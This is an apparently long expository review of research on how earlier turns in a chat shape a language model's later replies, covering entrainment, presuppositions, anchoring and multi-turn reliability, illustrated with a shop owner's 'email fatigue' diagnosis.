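The second explanation starts from training. Real documents stay on a subject and keep to a style, so a model that has to predict the next word does better if it works out what sort of document it is in. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call this hidden property of a document a concept. If k stands for a possible concept, the prediction is

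p(reply | context) = Σ_k p(reply | k) × p(k | context)

The context changes the probabilities of the concepts, and each concept makes certain replies more likely. To test this idea, Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents with hidden concepts and trained small models on them. The models learned to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. LSTMs, an older type of network that does not depend on attention heads, did too, so a model can follow the pattern of earlier text without the attention heads that Niu and colleagues studied.

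In the shop conversation, repeating the email explanation is good evidence that the next message will also contain it, even though the repetition adds no evidence about why orders fell. A model could therefore carry a wrong diagnosis forward even while applying Bayes' theorem perfectly to predict what comes next in the text. Training on helpful and accurate answers should work against this, but the model still builds each reply by predicting text.

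Under this account, behaviour can change slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it is continuing a conversation with a careless assistant, and each careless reply in the history multiplies those odds by 4. The probability is then 6% after three careless replies, 51% after five and 94% after seven.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) report curves of this shape in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant says whether it would make certain statements. All the answers fit one personality, such as a narcissist's. As exchanges were added, the model's own next answer hardly changed at first, then moved rapidly towards that personality, then levelled off. Later examples carried less weight than earlier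 ones, so the change was more gradual than in the invented calculation. The researchers also pushed the model towards or away from the personality by altering its internal vectors. One Bayesian formula described the effects of both the examples and the vector changes. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Other processes can also produce an S-shaped curve, so a close fit does not prove that the network stores probabilities for different personalities. Researchers also disagree about what the model does when several concepts are plausible. The formula from Xie and colleagues averages over them. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposes that a model may instead select the most probable concept and use only that one. If so, a concept with a 60% probability would determine the whole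 reply, and the user would see no sign of the alternative at 40%.

### Where the explanations differ

Contextual entrainment predicts that placing the word "Promotion" before a question about mangoes makes the model more likely to produce that word. The evidence account does not obviously predict this, since a random word reveals little about the text. It could explain the effect if the model has learned that words in real documents tend to recur. Entrainment would then be a learned habit of prediction, but this explanation gives no reason to expect a small share of heads to be responsible for much of it.

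The explanations also imply different effects for denials. The sentence "Email fatigue is not the cause" contains the phrase "email fatigue", so entrainment alone would make that phrase more probable in the next reply. If the model treats its context as evidence, a clear denial should make it less likely to keep giving email fatigue as the cause. Niu and colleagues did not include denials in their experiments, so their results don't show which effect occurs.

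Only the evidence account predicts that a pattern can continue when the later text repeats none of the earlier words. In the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, the answer that fit the personality was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so repeating the more frequent word would not have produced the right pattern. The account also predicts that earlier mistakes on one subject make mistakes on another more likely. When the earlier mistakes are the model's own, this effect is called self-conditioning.

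Both processes can operate in the same reply. In Liu and Chu's tests on opinions, the boost for repeating a sentence exactly was 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) and 3.35 in the largest one tested (32 billion). The boost for a different sentence that supported the item grew from 0.06 to 0.27. Liu and Chu conclude that larger models depend less on repeating words and more on the topic and style of what they have read.

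An earlier study of model size supports only part of that conclusion. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with between 111 million and 13 billion weights and found that larger models resisted misinformation better but copied random words more. As size increased, the boost for a word in a false statement about the subject in question shrank from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost for a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. For false statements, Liu and Chu found a slight increase with size instead. Kukreja and colleagues scored a single next word in older models without instruction tuning, whereas Liu and Chu scored a whole sentence. It isn't safe to extend either result to the much larger models behind current chat assistants.

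### Persistence from one answer to the next

*Old Habits Die Hard*, which Simhi and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, connects behaviour over several turns with the model's internal vectors. It covers three behaviours: giving false answers, refusing requests, and sycophancy. The researchers treat a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. There are two states, because each reply either shows the behaviour (+) or does not (−). The trace adds the probabilities of staying in each state:

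trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −)

If the previous reply makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability p whether or not that reply showed it, so the trace is p + (1 − p) = 1. Simhi and colleagues take a trace above 1 as the sign of what they call carryover. The trace can exceed 1 even when the behaviour usually doesn't repeat. In one sycophancy test, it was 1.14 although a sycophantic reply followed another only 25% of the time, because sycophantic replies were even less common after non-sycophantic ones.

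The researchers arranged the questions in each of six datasets so that every question was next to a similar one, then built conversations by posing runs of neighbouring questions to three models with public weights. They ran 100 conversations for each model and dataset. The mean trace was 1.31, with values of almost 1.6 for refusal and just over 1.1 for false answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested on four of the datasets, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

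The researchers then took the model's internal vectors at the first token of each reply, averaged them separately for replies with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal and between 6 and 14 degrees for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between angle and trace was 0.78. When a model switched from one state to the other, its vector turned through only 77% of the angle on average. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a geometric trap, in which widely separated states are hard to leave.

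Like autocorrelation, a trace above 1 can come from a run of hard questions even when no answer influences another. Suppose a conversation consists of two equally long blocks of questions. The model gets 90% wrong in the hard block and 30% wrong in the easy one, and every answer is independent of the one before. Now take pairs of neighbouring answers within the blocks:

P(both wrong) = (0.9² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.45

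P(wrong) = (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6

P(wrong | wrong) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75

P(right | right) = [(0.1² + 0.7²) / 2] / 0.4 = 0.625

The trace is 1.375, higher than the mean in the study. In general, independent answers in long blocks give

trace = 1 + Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

where p is the error rate of a block and m is the average error rate. Here that is 1 + 0.09 / 0.24. Putting similar questions next to each other creates just such blocks. Refusal is especially open to this explanation, because a model that properly refuses one request for instructions to cause harm should refuse a similar one next.

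Simhi and colleagues ran several further tests. The table sets their main result beside two of them.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question after different replies (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
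| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling the questions reduced the mean trace to 1.06. This fits the researchers' conclusion that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but it could also have happened without any carryover. Shuffling breaks up the blocks, which in the worked example would be enough to bring the trace down to 1. The remaining excess over 1 is more informative, because unrelated neighbouring questions can't account for it, but it is small, and close to zero for false answers.

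A test that alternated between two topics has the same problem. Alternating eliminated the correlation between trace and angle, which Simhi and colleagues attribute to the interruption of the topic. But independent answers would also lose their persistence if the topics alternated. In the worked example, alternating hard and easy questions would put each answer next to one from the other block, and the trace would fall to 0.625.

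The last column of the table comes from the most useful control, in which Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and compared what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did when the preceding reply had shown the behaviour and when it had not. Each trace is the sum of the two percentages they report for that dataset. (The labels on the two rows of percentages seem to be swapped, but this does not affect the sums.) The average trace is 1.10. The comparison with the first column is rough, since that column averages three models, but it suggests that most of the original excess over 1 came from the arrangement of the questions. Even 1.10 may be too high, because if the percentages pool all the selected questions, those that usually draw a refusal may also be the ones that more often follow a refusal.

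The correlation with the angle isn't conclusive either, and Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't demonstrate causation. Refusals often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", and answers begin in many ways, so vectors at the first token should differ sharply whether or not an earlier refusal had any effect.

There is good evidence that the conversation history changes some answers. The models always chose the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical replies. Yet Llama's behaviour differed between conversations for 9% to 33% of the questions that appeared in more than one, depending on the dataset. These differences could come from anything earlier in the conversation, including the user's other questions. Armstrong's experiment, which changed only one "Yes" or "No" in the model's earlier reply, is better evidence that a model's own words affect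 what it says next.

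## How shared terms carry assumptions

Contextual entrainment would lead a model to repeat "email fatigue" even if the phrase meant nothing, but the phrase also implies that the shop's emails have worn its customers out. People who settle on a name for something often settle on a way of thinking about it too, and psychologists were studying this decades before chat assistants existed.

### How people settle on a name

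Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) watched pairs of students build it. The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Every card showed a tangram, an abstract black figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as the director's. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

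Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director began by saying that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating" with two arms out in front. Two rounds later the director called it "the person ice skating, with two arms", and by the end "the ice skater". The director had dropped "looks like" and replaced "a person" with "the ice skater", as if the card really showed one. The short names worked well, and the pairs made errors only 2% of the time.

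Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the change as a process of proposal and acceptance. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more detail or suggests something else. She can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation continue, which signals that she believes she has understood, though she may be wrong. In the shop conversation, "email fatigue" becomes a shared term without explicit agreement when the owner uses the phrase and the model answers the next question.

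Psychologists call this convergence on the same words lexical entrainment. (Contextual entrainment is a different effect that needs no second speaker.) *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems* (Shi, Sen and Lipani, 2023) cites a finding that people in two different conversations choose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time. The choice varies much less within one conversation.

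The names in the tangram game also came to depend less on which cards were left. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive card, because there were fewer figures left to confuse. In the sixth round, the decline was only 0.4 words per card. This is weak evidence on its own, because a description of eight words can't get much shorter.

Brennan and Clark tested the same idea more directly in 1996, in three experiments with everyday objects. When a director had to pick out one shoe among several, "shoe" was not enough, so the director might say "loafer". After the researchers took the other shoes away, "shoe" would have been enough, but directors often kept saying "loafer". They were more likely to do this if they had used the term often, and less likely with a new partner. Brennan and Clark concluded that the pairs had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary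 agreement about how to think of an object. People can abandon a pact when it stops working, but they may also keep it after they no longer need it.

Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reports that people often adopt the words a computer system uses, in both typed and spoken conversations. So "email fatigue" could become their shared term whether the owner or the model said it first.

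### Taking something for granted

A name for a suspected cause can fail less visibly than a name for a tangram, because the cause may not exist. When a tangram's name fails, the matcher picks up the wrong card and the pair soon find out.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. Someone who says "I have to take my dog to the vet" asserts that the trip is necessary and takes for granted that they have a dog. A listener who had never heard of the dog will usually just add it to what they know about the speaker. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker analysed presuppositions as what speakers treat as common ground. David Lewis called the listener's adjustment "accommodation" in 1979. On his account, if a remark needs a presupposition to make sense and nobody objects, the presupposition normally becomes part of the conversation at that moment.

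Listeners are more likely to accommodate a presupposition if it is plausible. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that listeners are less likely to go along with "I have to take my penguin to the vet", which presupposes that the speaker has a penguin. They also cite experiments in which people processed presuppositions faster and less thoroughly than assertions, and research which found that presuppositions are often more persuasive.

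Ordinary disagreement does not remove a presupposition. "I don't have to take my dog to the vet" still implies that I have a dog, and so does the question "Do I have to take my dog to the vet?" Linguists call this projection. Some presuppositions also project from sentences with "if". *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up". Most listeners conclude that John has a sister, whether or not he flies. But "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may imply only that John has a wetsuit if he dives.

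Azin and colleagues asked 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, to rate how likely such presuppositions were to be true. People took both probability and context into account. The models matched human ratings to varying degrees, and those that matched best often gave incoherent reasons. A human-like answer is therefore not good evidence that a model has identified a sentence's presupposition.

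The shop owner might write, "If we halve the number of emails, the email fatigue should ease." This resembles the sentence about John's sister. It sounds tentative, but only the halving is hypothetical, and the owner takes for granted that the email fatigue exists.

To stop a presupposition from entering the common ground, someone has to interrupt and question it. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research finding that someone in a conversation corrects or queries the other about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian also cites a study finding that people do this less when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. If the owner is less inclined to query the model's wording, it matters more whether the model queries the owner's.

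### "How do we reduce the email fatigue?"

Suppose the owner asks this at turn 8. The word "the" implies that this shop's customers have email fatigue. That sounds plausible because marketers use the phrase for a problem that some businesses do have, but this shop may not be one of them.

The singular noun also groups several things together. Some customers may have unsubscribed, others may have stopped opening the emails, and others may have bought enough of the product to last a year. Because one name covers all of these, the owner is likely to look for one remedy.

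The phrase "email fatigue" then implies that emails made the customers tired. In this conversation, it also implies that the fatigue caused repeat orders to fall. The owner originally wanted to know why they had fallen, and asking only how to reduce email fatigue makes sense as a next step only if the fatigue was the cause.

The model could reply, "A lighter mailing schedule won't reduce it." This reply contradicts a plan the owner may favour, but it accepts all of these assumptions.

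At turn 3, the model said only that customers may be tired of the emails, which anyone could easily doubt. That guess is now called "email fatigue", which sounds like an established condition. The natural questions are then how bad it is and when it started, and a person can discuss these at length without asking whether it exists.

The short name also leaves out the hedge "may", which has no obvious place in it. The owner could say "possible email fatigue", but speakers tend to drop extra words from a name they use repeatedly, as the director did with "looks like". Later replies may then treat the guess as a fact, as they may when a summary drops "possibly".

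Finally, the name has changed which answers are relevant. "Why did repeat orders fall?" could be answered with "the emails", "slow deliveries", "a price rise" or "a new competitor". "How do we reduce the email fatigue?" could be answered with "send fewer emails" or "let customers choose how often they hear from us", but slow deliveries would be out of place. This can happen even if the model has no false view of the cause. If asked directly, it might give only a 50% probability that the emails caused the drop, and still suggest only changes to the mailing schedule when the owner asks how to reduce the fatigue.

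These effects can occur separately. "Suspected email fatigue" keeps the hedge but still directs attention to emails. "The spring slump" turns several changes into one thing without naming a cause.

### Do models object?

Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German, each falsely presupposing that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had applauded when Janine Wissler, of the left-wing party Die Linke, stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. The researchers put each question three times to GPT-4o and to two small models with public weights. Seven annotators then judged whether each reply rejected the presupposition, accepted it or left the matter unclear.

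The same team used less absurd falsehoods in a companion study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025). They took the positions four German parties had stated before the 2024 European elections and wrote 882 questions that presupposed the opposite. For example, they asked whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU favoured replacing the euro with a national currency. Both studies belong to a benchmark called FLEX.

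| Model | Rival conferences: rejected | accepted | unclear | Party positions: rejected | accepted | unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o rejected most of the false claims about conferences in one study but fewer than half of those about party positions in another. One likely reason is that the claims about party positions were more plausible. Within the conference study, GPT-4o rejected 94% of the claims about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about ordinary ones, such as speeches. Plausibility does not explain why smaller models rejected slightly more of the claims about party positions than of those about conferences. The study of party positions counted an admission of ignorance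 as a rejection, which may have raised the smaller models' rejection rates.

If plausibility does matter, a term like "email fatigue" is a hard case. The owner adopted the phrase because it sounded right.

To check whether the models just didn't know what the parties stood for, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked six direct questions about each position, three with the correct answer "yes" and three with "no." For positions on which GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts for 53% of the corresponding loaded questions. For the other 47%, it failed to object at least once, even though it had answered the direct questions correctly.

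GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to human face-saving, in which people avoid contradicting each other to keep relations smooth. A bias towards "yes" would also produce these figures.

These studies used single questions and models from 2024, and newer models may object much more often. The studies also analysed only false presuppositions, so a model that objected to every question would have scored perfectly. The finding most likely to carry over is that having a fact available and using it to challenge a question are separate abilities.

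*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asks whether models that reason before they reply handle presuppositions better. It cites evidence that such models are better at judging users' claims, but it found no clear answer about presuppositions in earlier research. It also describes an earlier study of health questions, in which models agreed with a claim more often the more strongly the question presupposed it, even when the claim was false. The shop owner's wording shifts toward stronger presupposition too, from "could it be the emails?" to "the email fatigue".

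False premises are harder to detect in real questions than in invented ones about magic shows. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. If a model were less confident when answering those, an application could use the drop as a warning. The paper measured how often a model was less confident on a randomly chosen question with a false premise than on a randomly chosen sound one. Five models scored between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

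Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound helped a little. Four of them scored between 0.64 and 0.67, but the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, judged almost every premise sound and scored 0.43. Measurements of the models' internal vectors separated the two kinds of question better than any of these outputs did, so the vectors apparently contained some information about doubtful premises that did not show up in the answers. The Qwen models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

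### The cost of objecting

A model made to check presuppositions more aggressively would also reject some true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods and model families on four benchmarks. Methods that improved performance on questions with false presuppositions consistently reduced it on questions with true ones. The main fault was in the fact-checking step, which often rejected presuppositions because it could not verify them.

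The balance depends on how common each kind of question is. If q is the share of questions with a false presupposition, and a_F and a_T are the accuracies on questions with false and true ones, overall accuracy is

A = q × a_F + (1 − q) × a_T

When q is 25%, as on the Reddit forum, a method has to gain three points on questions with false presuppositions for every point it loses on questions with true ones, or overall accuracy falls. For example, if it raises a_F from 40% to 60% but lowers a_T from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 77.5% to 75%. These accuracies are invented, but *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me* also found that expected accuracy fell overall with a realistic mix of questions.

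The owner is assuming the email explanation, and the model cannot verify it from its training because the evidence is in the shop's own records. Telling the owner that email fatigue does not exist would be as unfounded as assuming that it does. A better reply would suggest ways to send fewer emails and add that nobody has yet checked whether more customers are unsubscribing.

### Do models adopt and keep a partner's terms?

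Older dialogue systems often did not reuse the user's wording. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user booking a hotel asks for a "confirmation number", and all four systems reply with a "reference number", which was more common in their training data or templates. Current language models have the user's wording in their input, which makes them more likely to repeat it, an effect called contextual entrainment.

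Speakers can repeat each other's words without forming a pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents built on models that handle both text and images can succeed in reference games like the tangram task, and come to use similar words, without forming agreements specific to one partner. It also warns that any two speakers who describe the same picture will share some vocabulary by chance. To show that interaction made a difference, a researcher has to compare real pairs with speakers who did the same task without interacting.

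Results on whether models form shared conventions are mixed. *TRACE* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhao and Conwell gave five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the same sort of tangram task as people. Over six rounds, the accuracy of human pairs rose from 78% to 96%, while pairs of models did not develop shared conventions to a comparable degree. But *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that models do form them, though not when paired with a person.

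Researchers can train models to form conventions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a speaker model and a listener model play simulated games with a set of images C. If t_1 to t_(i−1) are the earlier rounds and c_i is the image the listener should choose, the speaker produces a description u_i with probability

S(u_i | C, t_1, ..., t_(i−1), c_i)

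The earlier rounds are part of the input, as earlier messages are in a chat, so the speaker can reuse a description that worked. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* notes that conventions emerge only when training rewards short messages as well as correct choices. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) detects a convention by measuring whether messages about the same item get shorter and whether they stop introducing new words.

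An ordinary chat assistant may not have been rewarded for brevity in this way, and may be slow to shorten "customers may be tired of the emails" on its own. In the shop conversation, the owner supplies the short name, so the assistant doesn't need to.

### Testing the name by itself

A name coined at turn 4 could plausibly change a diagnosis at turn 20, because models tend to repeat words from their context and often accept what a question takes for granted. But this is an inference from separate findings, and they don't show how large the effect would be. The presupposition studies use single questions, and the reference games use pictures that both players can see, so neither tests the effect directly.

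An experiment could measure it by varying only the name. The researchers would write a set of long conversations like the one about the shop, each with a problem whose real cause they know. They would then prepare four versions of each:

| Version | Words used for the email explanation throughout |
|---|---|
| Causal name | "email fatigue" |
| Neutral name | "explanation A" |
| Hedged sentence | "the possibility that customers are tired of the emails" |
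| Invented word | "dorving", which the owner defines once as customers being tired of the emails |

All the other words would stay the same, apart from small changes for grammar. Each version would end with the new fact about delivery times and a question that avoids the name, such as "Why did repeat orders fall?" The outcome would be the probability that the model mentions deliveries as a likely cause. If c_name and c_neutral are the histories with the causal and neutral names, the effect of the name is

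L = p(deliveries | c_neutral) − p(deliveries | c_name)

A positive L would mean that the model was less likely to consider deliveries after a conversation about "email fatigue" than after one about "explanation A". If the hedged sentence had the same effect as the causal name, the effect would come from the repeated discussion of emails rather than from the name. The invented word "dorving" would help separate the name's meaning from its wording, since it has the same definition as "email fatigue" but does not contain "email".

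Emails should be the real cause in some of the cases, so that a model can't do well just by switching to whatever explanation came last. If the model mentioned deliveries in 55% of conversations with the neutral name and 40% with the causal one, the researchers would need about 170 independent conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they compared versions of the same case and the results were correlated.

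Even this design would miss part of the effect, because it fixes the user's messages in advance. A real owner who thinks in terms of email fatigue would also ask different questions.

### When a shared term is harmless

Shared terms make long conversations possible. The tangram pairs saved more than 30 words per figure. Shi and colleagues cite research in which lexical repetition in the first five minutes predicted whether two people would succeed at their task. Another study they cite linked the shared use of common words to task success and more natural-sounding dialogue. These are correlations, which may arise because people who already understand each other both share more words and do better. Shi and colleagues also caution that more entrainment does not always mean a better conversation.

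Stable terms also prevent confusion. If the owner asks about "repeat orders" and the model replies with a figure for "returning purchases", the owner has to work out whether the two are the same. Once they agree on one definition, the owner and the model can compare repeat orders by month, then by product, and use each result in the next step without explaining the term again.

The risk depends on what a person has to assume in order to use a term:

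| Term | What its users assume | What could prove them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan B" | The conversation contains a second plan | The conversation itself |
| "Repeat order", defined as a second purchase within 90 days | Nothing about why people buy | Nothing, though the definition may be unsuitable |
| "The March drop" | Orders fell in March | Sales figures |
| "Email fatigue" | Emails tired the customers and so reduced orders | Unsubscribes, opened emails, a survey of customers |
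| "The courier problem" | Slow deliveries reduced orders | Delivery records, complaints, a survey of customers |

The first two are stipulated names, so the owner and the model can use them freely. "The March drop" contains a factual claim that the owner can check in minutes. "Email fatigue" and "the courier problem" each contain an untested cause. Replacing one with the other at turn 20 would still assume a cause, while asking the question again without either name would leave the cause open.

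A causal name can also become accurate. The owner had no good reason to use "email fatigue" at turn 8, but it would be a fair summary of the evidence if the owner surveyed former customers and most said they had left because of the emails.

A false description can also be harmless if nobody reasons from it. The tangram was not an ice skater, but the name worked because the matcher needed it only to find the right card. The shop owner, however, uses "email fatigue" to decide what to do about falling orders, so it matters whether the description is true.

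## How early answers become anchors

The guess behind "email fatigue" could have influenced the model's later answers even if nobody had named it. Research on this effect began with studies of people estimating numbers.

### Anchoring in people

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed that people often make an estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually by too little. Different starting points therefore lead to different estimates, an effect Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring.

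In their best-known experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A common index of anchoring divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

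(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 would mean that they moved as much as the wheel's number did.

In another experiment, people produced the anchor themselves. School students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6...) and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. With no time to finish, they apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

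Both kinds of anchor occur in chats. A user may supply one by asking, "Is £5,000 too much for a new website?", or the model may write one in an early reply. The number on the wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has is a mistake. But a model's earlier answer reflects the facts available at the time, so staying close to it is often right and does harm only when later answers stay closer than the facts justify.

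### Anchors in the prompt

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports a test that put the United Nations question to language models with the same two numbers. The study leaves this question out of its rankings because the models' training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used less famous questions. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, read descriptions of decisions that a manager has to make. Each came in two versions, one of which contained an irrelevant number. The models chose from 7 or 11 numbered options, ten times for each version. If μ_with and μ_without are the average options chosen and n is the number of options, the shift is

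s = (μ_with − μ_without) / (n − 1)

with the sign set so that a positive shift is towards the anchor. The average was +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. Every model shifted towards the anchor, by between 0.11 and 0.20. The models were not simply copying human errors, because four of the other five biases that Kraishan tested ran opposite to the human pattern in all seven.

Anchoring did not weaken when models reasoned longer before answering. But the test covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever nonzero limit Kraishan requested. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift on all the anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be chance.

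Kraishan used only five anchoring questions, and results of this kind depend heavily on the set-up. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying factors such as the model, the system prompt, the question and the distance of the anchor. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative, where answers moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive. A researcher who reported only a few of these versions could claim that models show anchoring, that they don't, or that they show the reverse. Kraishan picked the five questions at random and fixed them before collecting any answers, which guards against choosing them for their results, but a different five could still give a different average.

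### A task in pieces

To study how a model's own early answers become anchors, researchers need conversations in which the model can answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues made such conversations from existing test questions. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

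The researchers turn each question into a sharded task by splitting it into shards, short messages that together contain the same information as the original. The first shard states the goal, and each later one adds a detail. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the model's latest reply.

One example concerns a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In pieces, the problem might unfold like this:

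| Turn | What the user reveals | Answer from the facts so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight | Unknown |
| 2 | His opponent is his sister | Unknown |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Unknown |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

When a model outputs "3 hours" at turn 4, its reasoning is correct given the information available at that point, but at turn 5 it has to revise the hourly rate.

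Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 questions for each of six tasks. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and spring 2025, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received each question in three forms: the original, a single message listing all the shards as bullet points, and one shard per turn. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, out of 100:

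| Task | Original question | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Writing commands for apps | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

With one shard per turn, GPT-4.1 kept an average of 62% of its original scores. The average for all 15 models was 61%. Every model scored lower on every task it attempted, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

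The models kept about 95% of their original scores on the bullet-point version, which shows that splitting the questions did not remove information they needed. This result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had discarded questions on which the models scored below 80% of their original score with the bullet points. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because apart from the summaries, most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window.

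The scoring favoured the sharded version because the model could make several attempts and was scored on its best one, whereas it had only one attempt at the original question. A sharded conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly.

### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Two models can have the same average for different reasons. Suppose both score 60% on ten questions, each asked ten times. One might solve the same six questions every time and never solve the other four. The other might solve nine of the questions in six or seven attempts out of ten. Laban and colleagues separate these patterns with two measures, calculated from the ten scores S for each question:

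aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Over the ten questions, the first model averages an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, and the second averages 90 for both.

When the models received one shard per turn, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Scores for good and bad conversations about the same question typically differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

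The split between aptitude and reliability depends on how the measures treat pass-or-fail tasks, which were four of the six. If a model goes from ten successes in ten conversations to three, the 90th percentile of its scores is still 100, so its aptitude is unchanged and the whole drop counts as lost reliability. High aptitude on these tasks therefore means only that a model can still find the answer in a minority of conversations. The model still has the skill, but whether it uses that skill is path-dependent, meaning it depends on how the conversation happens to go.

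In the first version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi (2025) report testing whether GPT-4o becomes more reliable when it chooses tokens less randomly. When the original question contained all the information, less random choices cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the information arrived one shard per turn, unreliability stayed at about 30, even with both the model and the simulated user making the least random choices. Even then, current systems can produce slightly different output from the same input, and a small difference in an early reply can apparently change the course of the whole conversation.

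Laban and colleagues took 31 questions that could be divided into as many as eight shards and compared coarser and finer divisions. Splitting a question across just two turns raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. These questions were more complicated than most in the study, so the increase may be smaller for simple requests.

### Early attempts and worse results

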